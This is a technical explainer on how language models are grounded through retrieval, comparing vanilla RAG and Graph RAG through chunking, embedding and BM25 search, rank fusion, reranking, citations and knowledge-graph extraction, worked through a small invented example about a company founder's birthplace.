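# Grounding language models through retrieval: vanilla RAG, Graph RAG and factual errors

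## Why language models are given outside information

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches outside text or data and adds it to the prompt, the text a language model receives before it writes an answer. A support chatbot that looks up a company's refund policy before replying uses RAG. So does a search engine that writes a paragraph above its list of links. The simplest form, vanilla RAG, retrieves separate passages by their similarity to the question, usually in one step. Graph RAG methods retrieve through a graph, a network of linked entities, passages or summaries. Developers use both to reduce false statements, although a model given true text can still give a false answer.

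### What a model stores in its parameters

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Numbers called parameters, or weights, determine what the function does, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Training runs the function over a very large body of text and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. The model picks up facts through this process, without anyone entering them by hand. If thousands of documents mention that Paris is the capital of France, training makes "Paris" a likely continuation of "The capital of France is". Researchers call information stored this way parametric knowledge.

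Nearly all current models alternate attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A feed-forward layer takes a vector x (a list of numbers representing the text so far) and computes f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where K and V are tables of parameters and f is a simple non-linear function. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this is almost a lookup. Each row of K is a key that responds to certain inputs, and the matching row of V is the value the layer then contributes, but neither row includes a date or a source.

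Language models can store a lot of knowledge in their parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated a capacity of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6 bits with a different method. Even at the lower figure, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the 2024 paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

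A model's knowledge still has gaps, mostly where the training text rarely mentions something. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among open models of known size, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, unlike on reasoning tests. On the most obscure tier, which includes questions about computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, the best models got roughly 22–28% right, and some of those correct answers were lucky guesses.

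A model can also store a fact in its parameters and fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check storage, they gave the model the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the text. To check recall, they asked ordinary questions, in two phrasings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason at length first. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, against 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

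These results look more favorable than Li's, presumably because anything with a Wikipedia page is fairly prominent. Either way, a model's memory is least reliable for rare facts.

### Old facts and failed corrections

Training text spans many years and stops at some cutoff, which may not be a single date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several models with multiple partial cutoffs. A model's parameters can therefore store both old and new versions of a fact, with nothing to mark which is current.

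Vietnam provided a clean test of this on July 1, 2025, when it merged its 63 provinces into 34 and many addresses changed province on the same day. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that had learned of the reform. When questions about old addresses didn't mention a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding just a date to the question recovered the right answer in up to 100% of cases, so the models knew the new provinces but defaulted to the old ones. Stating today's date in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) worked much less well. In a small follow-up with 80 addresses and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province at least 68% of the time.

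Retraining a large model from scratch fixes this but is very expensive. Model editing is a cheaper method that alters selected weights to change one answer. Earlier papers reported success rates of about 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that much of this success came from how those papers ran their tests, which fed the correct words back to the model as it wrote and cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. When the edited models had to answer unaided, the average success rate was 38.5%, and after 1,000 edits in a row it was about 10%. The models tested are now old and had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for newer or larger ones. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) lists another known weakness of storing knowledge in weights, which is that an edit does not spread to the facts that follow from it. For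 example, after an edit changes who a country's president is, the model still names the former president's spouse as the current president's spouse.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, can make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a mixture of known and new facts. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on other facts they had known fell by about 15 points. Training only on known facts caused no such drop. A method that keeps the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy of itself cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as much. But each batch of news would still require another training run, and *InstructReplay* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which retrieval beat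 unsupervised fine-tuning as a way to add knowledge.

### How text in the prompt differs

A model can also use information from text in its prompt. As the model processes this text, each layer computes temporary values, called activations, and keeps some of them for use while the answer is being written. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) describes this as a second kind of memory, which lets the model handle new questions without changing its parameters. The model's software discards the stored values once the answer is complete, as *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) notes.

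So a developer can replace a prompt passage tomorrow, put a date on it, show it only to users with permission, and print it beside the answer for checking. None of this is practical with a fact spread across the weights. It suits three gaps in particular:

- Events after training, such as last week's election.
- Private documents, such as a firm's contracts or a patient's records, which were never in the training text.
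- Rare facts, which the model may have seen once or twice and cannot reliably reproduce.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, showed that replacing the documents a model retrieves from can update its answers without retraining. They chose 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked one model who held each post, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. With the wrong year's copy, accuracy was 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

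The parameters do not go away, however, and the two sources can disagree. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points to studies in which models often ignored supplied text that conflicted with what they had learned in training. In tests reported in *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025), reliance on parametric knowledge in such conflicts grew as the prompt got longer. Retrieved passages can conflict with each other as well. When Phan and Nguyen supplied passages from both before and after the Vietnamese reform, small models that had never learned of it gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, against 0–5% for five models that had. (The five also differed in size or maker, so prior knowledge may not be the whole reason.)

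### From question answering to search products

RAG grew out of open-domain question answering, the task of answering factual questions from a large document collection without being told which document to use. In 2017, DrQA searched Wikipedia and then marked the text that answered the question. ORQA and REALM trained the search component together with a language model. These systems could only copy an answer out of a document. Other researchers instead had large models answer from their parameters alone.

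Lewis and colleagues combined the two approaches and called the result retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Their system gave passages from Wikipedia to BART, a text-writing model with 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, a standard test set, its answers exactly matched the reference answers 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval.

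They had trained their search component and their writing model together. Es, James and colleagues (2023) recount in *Ragas* that later researchers found that adding retrieved documents to the input of an ordinary model also works well. This mattered commercially because people who rented a model over the internet, without access to its weights, could now use the method. Retrieval then spread to chatbots with web search, to assistants that answer from a company's own files, and to Google's AI Overviews. People now use "RAG" for all of these.

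### False answers and unfaithful answers

A factual error is a statement that is false about the world. An unfaithful answer says something that the retrieved material does not support, whether or not it is true. The two come apart easily. Suppose that someone asks in 2026 how many provinces Vietnam has, and the system retrieves either a current passage or a stale one:

| Retrieved passage | Model answers "34" | Model answers "63" |
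|---|---|---|
| "Vietnam has 34 provinces" (2026) | True and supported | False and unsupported |
| "Vietnam has 63 provinces" (2024) | True and unsupported | False and supported |

The bottom right cell is a problem for retrieval because the model did what its designers wanted, yet the user got a wrong number with a citation. The case in the bottom left cell also occurs in practice. The system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8% of Natural Questions items correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer, but a reader cannot check such answers against the source.

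The distinction between faithfulness and factuality comes from work on summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of them. Some additions were correct, as when one system dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article gave no year. But when these models added material from outside the article, it was wrong over 90% of the time. That error rate should be lower for models that have learned more, and even in 2020 the models pretrained on general text had the highest share of true additions.

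"Hallucination" can mean either fault, which makes published hallucination rates hard to compare. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) set out the two definitions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under the faithfulness definition, an answer is a hallucination if it makes even one claim that the reference text doesn't support. Under the factual definition, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and untrue. They compared automatic graders with human labels of factual correctness on 900 answers. Graders with faithfulness-style instructions tended to flag correct answers as hallucinations. For most pairings of grader and model, rewording the instruction to ask about factual correctness brought the grader's labels closer to the human ones.

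### Kinds of question and basic measures

How much retrieval can help depends on the question. A single-fact question ("Who is the President of Peru?") needs one passage. A multi-hop question needs two or more facts joined together, often from different passages. For example, finding out who was prime minister when the author of *Middlemarch* was born requires knowing that George Eliot wrote the novel, that she was born in 1819, and who was prime minister that year. A corpus-wide question concerns a whole collection, such as the main complaints in 5,000 customer letters, and no single passage answers it. An unanswerable question cannot be settled from the available material, so the model should decline to answer, which is called abstention.

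Even without retrieval, multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, are harder for language models than single-fact questions. In Valjakka and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters made factual errors in 72.3% of answers to HotpotQA, a multi-hop test set, and in 30.3% of answers to TriviaQA, a single-fact one.

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. It usually counts "I don't know" and a confident falsehood as equally bad, so a system can become more accurate by guessing more. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer. It combines precision P (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall R (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer) as 2PR/(P + R). If the reference is "Ho Chi Minh City" and the model writes "Ho Chi Minh City in Vietnam", then P is 4/6,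 R is 1 and F1 is 0.8. But F1 can also give credit to a wrong answer, as when "63 provinces" scores 0.5 against the reference "34 provinces".

Two measures assess retrieval alone. Evidence recall is the share of the needed evidence that the system retrieved, and context precision is the share of the retrieved material that was needed. If a question requires two passages and the system retrieves five, including only one of the two it needs, evidence recall is 1/2 and context precision is 1/5.

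Faithfulness measures how much of an answer is supported by the retrieved text. Es and colleagues use a language model to split the answer into short statements and check each one against that text. The score is the fraction of statements that are supported. The higher-scoring answer matched the human annotators' choice in 95% of comparisons, but the test was easy because one answer in each pair came from a model that had seen the source passage and the other from a model that had not. The score also doesn't measure whether an answer is true. For example, an answer of "63", copied from the 2024 passage about Vietnam, gets a perfect faithfulness score even though it is wrong.

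## How vanilla RAG finds passages and answers from them

Before anyone asks a question, a vanilla RAG system splits the documents into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers and stores the results in an index. When a question arrives, the system searches the index, puts the few best matches into a prompt and has a language model write an answer. Any of these steps can lose a fact that the answer needs, and later steps usually can't recover it.

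Take a collection of just four passages, about people and companies that don't exist:

- A: "Orla Finch founded Kestrel Labs."
- B: "Orla Finch was born in Tromsø."
- C: "Kestrel Labs has an office in Oslo."
- D: "Mara Lind, founder of Brightwater, was born in Bergen."

A user asks where the founder of Kestrel Labs was born. Working out the answer, Tromsø, requires both passages A and B, so this is a multi-hop question.

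### Splitting documents into passages

Developers usually call the passages chunks and measure them in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. A hundred tokens are roughly 75 English words. The simplest method cuts the text every few hundred tokens and overlaps neighboring passages slightly, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one passage may appear whole in the next. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, without overlap. Passages have since become longer. OpenAI's documentation for a file-search tool lists a default of 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400.

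Documents need to be split because a single vector, or list of numbers, describes a long document poorly. In tests reported in *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026), searching with one vector per document worked as well as searching with passages when the documents had 4,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the score for single vectors fell to 0.08, while the scores for passages of 512 or 1,024 tokens stayed above 0.64.

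But a passage cut out of its document can lose the context that shows what it refers to. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a question about ACME Corp's revenue growth in the second quarter of 2023. The passage with the answer reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which names neither the company nor the quarter. Similarly, if an article said "Orla Finch founded Kestrel Labs. She was born in Tromsø", a cut between the two sentences would leave a passage about an unnamed woman born in Tromsø. A longer passage would keep both sentences together and make the question easy to answer.

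The best passage length depends on the material. *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025) found that passages of 64 to 128 tokens worked best for short factual answers, while technical questions needed much longer ones. On TechQA, a set of technical support questions, the top result was right for 16.5% of questions with 128-token passages and 61.3% with 512-token passages.

Studies appear to disagree on whether more elaborate ways of choosing passage boundaries help. Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) compared 36 methods in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*. They found that passages made of two whole paragraphs put a relevant result first about 24% of the time, against 2–3% for fixed-length cuts. In *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026) found fixed-length cuts hard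 to beat. Their fixed-length method took under a second per dataset, and a language model gave the resulting answers an average score of 3.76 out of 5. The best method that finished on every dataset, which splits where the topic seems to shift, took about five minutes and scored 3.86. Two methods that use a language model to split the text averaged 8 and 15 hours on the datasets they finished, and exceeded a 48-hour limit on several others.

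The two results are compatible because Shaukat and colleagues used fixed-length passages of 100 characters, about one sentence, while Śmigielski and colleagues used 512 tokens. So very short passages do badly, but once passages are a few paragraphs long, their exact boundaries matter much less. Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about 512-token passages in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, using eight methods and three embedding models.

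To address lost context, Anthropic has a language model write 50 to 100 tokens of explanation for each passage ("This chunk is from an SEC filing on ACME corp's performance...") and stores the explanation with the passage. In its own tests, this cut the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 3.7%. In other tests, *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) reported a gain of 2 to 3 percentage points on financial reports, but Caspari and colleagues found that the method rarely beat plain passages on Wikipedia articles and web pages. That may be because an encyclopedia names its subject more often than a company filing does. Putting the document's title before each passage costs almost nothing and did well in most of Caspari and colleagues' tests.

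### Embeddings and nearest-neighbor search

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Akarsu and colleagues used vectors of 3,072 numbers, and OpenAI's tool shortens vectors from the same model to 256. The system embeds every passage in advance and embeds the question when it arrives. It then compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector p, usually by cosine similarity:

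cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The top half multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom half divides by their lengths, so only their direction affects the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1.

Suppose the four passages get these similarities to the question (the numbers are invented): A 0.82, C 0.71, D 0.66 and B 0.48. If the prompt has room for three passages, the system takes A, C and D and misses B. Evidence recall is 1/2 and context precision is 1/3.

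It's not hard to see why B would come last. The question mentions Kestrel Labs and a founder, and B mentions neither. The system computed B's vector in advance from B alone, so nothing in that vector connects Orla Finch to Kestrel Labs. C has the company's name in it and D has almost the same wording as the question, which makes both look relevant. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) documented this kind of error in real embedding models, which can rank short passages, and passages that repeat the question's words, above the one that contains the answer. (There are also mathematical limits on which rankings vectors of a given length can produce at all.)

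Some systems rewrite the question to try to bring it closer to the passages. In a method called HyDE, a language model makes up a passage that might answer the question, and the system searches with that passage's embedding. When Akarsu and colleagues tested HyDE on financial questions, it lowered the share of questions with the right document in the top five from 58.7% to 54.4%. They attribute the drop to made-up figures steering the search toward the wrong reports.

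With millions of passages, comparing the question to every vector is slow, so most systems use an approximate index. A popular one, HNSW, links each vector to some of its near neighbors. These links only record that two vectors are close, unlike the named relations in a knowledge graph. The search starts at one vector and keeps moving to a neighbor closer to the question until no neighbor is closer. This is fast but can miss some of the closest passages.

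Studies disagree about how much approximate search hurts the answers. *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) reported that no HNSW setting it tried could match the answer accuracy of exact search while being more than twice as fast. *ANN Search* (2026) found that settings that miss many of the nearest passages can still lead to answers of the same quality. Both findings can be true because the effect depends on what the search returns in place of the missed passages. If the collection repeats a fact in ten places, missing one of them does no harm. An exact search over the four invented similarities also returns A, C and D, so approximation is not the reason B is missed.

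A bigger collection makes the search harder because more passages compete for the same few places in the results. With plain 512-token passages and one of their embedding models, Caspari and colleagues found 82.7% of the relevant documents in the top 100 results when the collection held 10,000 web documents, and 57.1% when it held a million. The drop on Wikipedia was much smaller, from 98.8% to 94.7%.

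### Keyword search with BM25

Embeddings are bad at exact strings. Anthropic's example is a search for "Error code TS-999", where an embedding model may return pages about error codes in general and miss the one about TS-999. Many systems therefore run an ordinary keyword search as well, usually with a scoring formula called BM25 that dates from the 1990s. For a question Q and a passage d, it adds up a score for each word t of the question:

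BM25(Q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl)]

IDF(t) = ln[1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5)]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in passage d, |d| is the passage's length in words, and avgdl is the average passage length. N is the number of passages, and n(t) is the number that contain t. IDF gives rare words more weight. The constant k₁ limits how much a word gains from repetition, and b controls the penalty for long passages. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives typical values of 1.5 for k₁ and 0.75 for b.

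The four passages are short enough to score by hand. Without its small words (where, was, the, of), the question contains "founder", "Kestrel", "Labs" and "born". "Founder" occurs in one of the four passages, so its IDF is ln(1 + 3.5/1.5), or 1.20. The other three words each occur in two passages and have an IDF of ln 2, or 0.69. After the adjustment for length, D scores 1.65, A 1.57, C 1.36 and B 0.73.

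So keyword search puts the wrong founder first, because A says "founded", which BM25 treats as a different word from "founder". Some systems avoid this by reducing words to a common stem. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) describes a system that leaves words unchanged so that people can see why a passage matched. If both words had the same stem, A would rank first and B would still be last.

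BM25 also misses paraphrases. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026) gives the example of one physics paper writing "beam-induced background" and another writing "backgrounds from muon decays" for the same thing. But BM25 can beat embeddings on documents full of fixed terms. In Akarsu and colleagues' test, with 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents, BM25 had the right document in its top five 64.4% of the time, compared with 58.7% for OpenAI's large embedding model.

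### Combining and reranking the results

Cosine similarities and BM25 scores are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. The usual solution, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each passage's rank in each list. The system adds up 1/(k + rank) for each passage across the lists, where k is a constant, usually 60.

| Passage | Similarity (invented) | BM25 score | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
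| A (founded Kestrel Labs) | 0.82, rank 1 | 1.57, rank 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 |
| D (Lind, Bergen) | 0.66, rank 3 | 1.65, rank 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323 |
| C (office in Oslo) | 0.71, rank 2 | 1.36, rank 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 |
| B (Finch, Tromsø) | 0.48, rank 4 | 0.73, rank 4 | 1/64 + 1/64 = 0.0313 |

Combining the lists leaves B last, because both searches rank it last for the same reason. Akarsu and colleagues found the same problem across many questions. Their combined search put the right document in the top five for 69.5% of questions, more than either search alone. But for 71% of the questions where it failed, neither search had the right document in its own top five. They used GPT-5.4 to sort 100 of the failures by cause, and it attributed 73 to tables, where "net income" and "2019" sit in separate cells and don't read like a sentence.

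Discarding the scores also has a drawback. With k at 60, a passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other gets 1/61, or 0.0164, which is less than the 2/120, or 0.0167, that a passage gets for coming 60th in both. The page about error code TS-999 could be outranked this way. A smaller k helps. In Akarsu and colleagues' test, lowering it from 60 to 10 raised the success rate from 69.5% to 71.6%, and an equal-weighted combination of the two searches' scores reached 72.6%. OpenAI's guide *Retrieval* describes a setting that lets developers choose how much each list counts.

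Many systems then add a reranker, typically a cross-encoder. This model processes the question and a passage together, rather than separately as an embedding model does, and outputs a relevance score for the pair. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) notes that this gives a more accurate ranking. Cross-encoders are slow because they can't compute anything before the question arrives, so systems only rerank a shortlist. *Multimodal Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Document Understanding using Open-Source SLMs* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes 75 candidates from each search and keeps the best 3. Anthropic reranked 150 candidates and kept 20.

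Reranking gave the largest gain of anything Akarsu and colleagues tried. With 50 candidates, it raised the share of questions with the right document in the top five from 69.5% to 81.6%. In a separate test of shortlist length, 100 candidates did better than 50. They also report a drop to 45.8% with 20 candidates, which they attribute to the right document not being on the shortlist. That explanation is odd because the combined search already had the right document in its top 20 for 87.7% of questions. In Anthropic's tests, reranking lowered the failure rate from 2.9% to 1.9% when the added explanations and BM25 were already in use.

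A reranker can't recover a passage that never made the shortlist. Even if B did make it, the cross-encoder would score B against the question without using A. It would have nothing to connect the founder of Kestrel Labs in the question with Orla Finch in B, so D might well score higher.

### From a weighted sum to a single prompt

The system now has its passages and has to give them to a language model. Lewis and colleagues did this quite differently from how developers do it now. Their model computed the probability of an answer y to a question x as

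p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over the top 5 or 10 passages z. The first factor, p(z|x), is the weight that the search component gives a passage. It is proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)), where d(z) and q(x) are the embeddings of the passage and the question. The second factor is the probability that the writing model produces the answer when it has the question and that one passage in front of it. Suppose that the search retrieves only C and D, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and that the writing model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.5 with C and 0.1 with D. "Oslo" then gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

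Since the weights are part of the formula, the search component can learn from the answers. Training raised the probability of the correct answers without anyone having to label the right passages. *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021) explains that the question encoder learns this way to give more weight to passages that help produce the right words. Lewis and colleagues kept the passage embeddings fixed, because changing them would have required rebuilding the index of 21 million passages during training.

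The formula has a weakness with questions like the one about Kestrel Labs. Even if the search had found all four passages, the writing model would receive only one at a time. B gives a birthplace but doesn't identify Orla Finch as the founder. Because D gives a birthplace, includes the word "founder" and has a higher weight, "Bergen" could easily come out ahead of "Tromsø", even though A and B together show that Tromsø is correct.

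Lewis and colleagues also built a second version, RAG-Token, which does the sum separately for each token of the answer:

p(y|x) ≈ Π Σ p(z|x) · p(yᵢ|x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The product runs over the tokens yᵢ, so different parts of an answer can come from different passages. When this version wrote a quiz clue that mentioned both *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*, it relied on a different passage for each title. But each token depends on one passage at a time, plus what the model has already written.

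Today's systems mostly don't compute the sum. They put all the selected passages into one prompt and give it to a model not trained for this purpose, which computes p(y|x, z₁, …, zₖ) directly. The big advantage is that the model's attention layers can connect the "Orla Finch" in A with the "Orla Finch" in B. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) used a typical setup as their standard RAG system, with passages of about 256 tokens, the top 10 by similarity, and Llama 3.1 models as released.

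The similarity scores no longer weight the passages, however. They determine which passages are included and perhaps their order, but once included, a passage that barely qualified is text like any other. The search component also no longer learns from wrong answers. Its makers trained it separately to find text that resembles or answers a question, which is not quite the same as finding text that this particular model needs.

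The developer also has to decide how many passages to include. Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 and found that 20 worked best, but warned that extra material can distract the model. OpenAI's file-search tool adds up to 20 by default. At 800 tokens each, that is 16,000 tokens, most of which may be irrelevant to the question. A limit of four passages would have included B, but in a real collection, hundreds of passages about founders, Oslo and birthplaces could rank ahead of it.

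### Answers and citations

The prompt contains instructions as well as the passages and the question. Akarsu and colleagues told the model to use only the supplied text and to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the answer wasn't there. That reply would be correct if the prompt contained passages A, C and D. A better reply would state that Orla Finch founded Kestrel Labs but that the passages don't include her birthplace.

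The model may instead answer "Oslo", giving the city where the company has an office as the founder's birthplace. Or it may answer "Bergen" because D contains a founder, the word "born" and a city, even though the founder is Mara Lind and the company is Brightwater. Every passage in the prompt is true, but both answers are factual errors, and they are also unfaithful because no passage supports them. A strong current model would probably answer correctly from three short sentences, but mistakes are more likely when those sentences are scattered over 16,000 tokens.

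If B had been in the prompt, the answer would probably have been "Tromsø". The system needed a second search, for "Where was Orla Finch born?", which matches B almost word for word. OpenAI's file-search tool breaks complex questions into several searches, but it can run them in parallel. The second search can include Finch's name only if the system reads A first.

Finding the right document doesn't guarantee a right answer. When Akarsu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the correct financial document, its answer matched the reference number only 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.6% when it relied on the combined search. Those figures are probably too low, because the benchmark's creators had reported 72–79% for models given the correct document. The prompt or the scoring may account for much of the difference. But even at 79%, about one answer in five was wrong.

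To produce citations, a system can number the passages in the prompt and ask the model to give the number of the passage that supports each statement. The software then turns the numbers into links. The model generates these numbers the same way as the rest of its answer, so they can be wrong too. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) evaluates citations with two measures. Citation recall checks whether the cited passages, taken together, support each statement, and citation precision checks whether each citation is needed.

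If the model writes that the founder of Kestrel Labs was born in Oslo and cites C, citation recall is 0 because C only mentions an office. If it has all four passages, answers "Tromsø" and cites only B, the answer is true but citation recall is still 0, because B doesn't identify Finch as the company's founder. Citing A and B gives a score of 1 for both citation recall and citation precision. Adding C would lower citation precision to 2/3.

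## How Graph RAG builds and searches a knowledge graph

Vanilla RAG missed passage B in the Kestrel Labs example because only passage A connects Orla Finch to the company. Graph RAG stores such connections in advance. If the index records that A and B mention the same Orla Finch, a search that starts at Kestrel Labs can reach Tromsø through her.

Most Graph RAG systems use a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities (people, companies, places) and whose edges are named relations between them. One fact in it is a triple, which has the form subject, relation, object. The four passages contain five triples:

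- From A: (Orla Finch, founded, Kestrel Labs)
- From B: (Orla Finch, born in, Tromsø)
- From C: (Kestrel Labs, has office in, Oslo)
- From D: (Mara Lind, founded, Brightwater) and (Mara Lind, born in, Bergen)

### Searching a graph that already exists

Some knowledge graphs existed before anyone connected a language model to them. The best-known public one is Wikidata, which volunteers edit. Many organizations keep their own, such as catalogs of parts or databases of drug interactions. People chose the relations in these graphs, so a relation such as "born in" should mean the same thing everywhere.

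A system can search such a graph by finding the entities that the question names, collecting the triples around them, and then doing the same for their neighbors. The first step from Kestrel Labs reaches Orla Finch and Oslo, and the next reaches Tromsø. The system then puts the triples into the prompt as text. Following every edge is easy in a small graph, but a country in Wikidata has links to a huge number of other entries, so the system has to choose which edges to follow by comparing embeddings or by asking a language model at each step. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier systems that put parts of a graph directly into the prompt, and one in which a language model moves through a graph of passages and tables.

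A language model can also translate the question into a database query. In SPARQL, the query language that Wikidata uses, the question about Kestrel Labs would look roughly like this:

`SELECT ?city WHERE { ?person :founded :KestrelLabs . ?person :bornIn ?city }`

Because `?person` occurs in both conditions, the database looks for someone who founded Kestrel Labs and then for that person's birthplace. It returns Tromsø if the graph contains the triples, and nothing otherwise. The query doesn't use a similarity score, so Mara Lind, who founded a different company, can't match.

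But the model can still write the wrong query, and an empty result is hard to interpret because the fact may be missing from the database or stored under a different relation name. The method also works only for questions that the available relations can answer. For example, no query over these five triples could show why Kestrel Labs chose Oslo.

### Extracting a graph from text

Most collections of emails, contracts or transcripts don't come with a graph, so a system has to build one. Microsoft GraphRAG, which Edge and colleagues introduced, uses a language model for this. GraphRAG first splits the documents into passages, as vanilla RAG does. The model lists the entities in each passage, giving each one a name, a type and a short description. It then lists the pairs of entities that are clearly related, describes each relationship and scores its strength.

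In an example from Edge and colleagues, a passage about the chipmaker NeoChip's first week on the stock market mentions that Quantum Systems acquired the company in 2016. The extracted relationship is that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded. That's a reasonable guess, but the passage doesn't say whether or when the ownership ended. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that the text may not state extracted relationships explicitly, so an unsupported statement can enter the index before anyone asks a question.

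Models also overlook entities, especially in long passages. In one test, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity mentions from passages of 600 tokens as from passages of 2,400. But longer passages need fewer model calls, so Microsoft GraphRAG checks for omissions, a step its developers call gleaning. The software shows the model the list of entities it extracted and asks whether the list is complete, and the model must answer yes or no. If the answer is no, the software tells the model that it missed many entities and asks for the rest. Edge and colleagues used passages of 600 tokens. Microsoft's *Indexing Dataflow*, a page of the software's documentation, gives a default of 300 and says the developers have had good experience with 1,200 tokens and one round of gleaning.

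The software then merges duplicates. If two passages mention an entity with the same name and type, it makes one node and collects the descriptions, which a language model combines into one. For Orla Finch, passage A might contribute "founder of Kestrel Labs" and passage B "a person born in Tromsø". The combined description would contain both facts, which is most of what is needed to answer the question. Relationships between the same two entities are merged in the same way, and the number of repeats becomes the weight of the edge.

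Edge and colleagues matched names exactly, so "Orla Finch" and "O. Finch" would become separate nodes, while two different people named Orla Finch would become one. They argue that duplicates do little harm because the clustering step usually puts them in the same group and the system summarizes them together. That's plausible for questions about a collection's main themes, but less convincing for multi-hop questions, where one missing link can remove the only route to the answer.

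### Clustering with the Leiden algorithm

The podcast transcripts that Edge and colleagues used, about a million tokens in 1,669 passages, produced a graph with 8,564 entities and 20,691 relationships. To summarize it, the system first divides the entities into communities, groups with many links inside and few links to the rest of the graph. A standard measure of how good such a division is, modularity, compares the links inside each community with the number that chance would produce. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, write it as

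H = (1/2m) Σ [e_c − γ · K_c² / (2m)]

where the sum runs over the communities c. The number of edges in the whole graph is m, and K_c is the sum of the degrees of the community's nodes (a node's degree is the number of edges it has). K_c²/(2m) is the expected figure if the same nodes, with the same degrees, had random links. The count e_c covers the edges inside the community, with each edge counted twice, once from each end. (Traag and colleagues just call it the number of edges, but the formula only works with the double count.) If edges have weights, the weights replace the counts.

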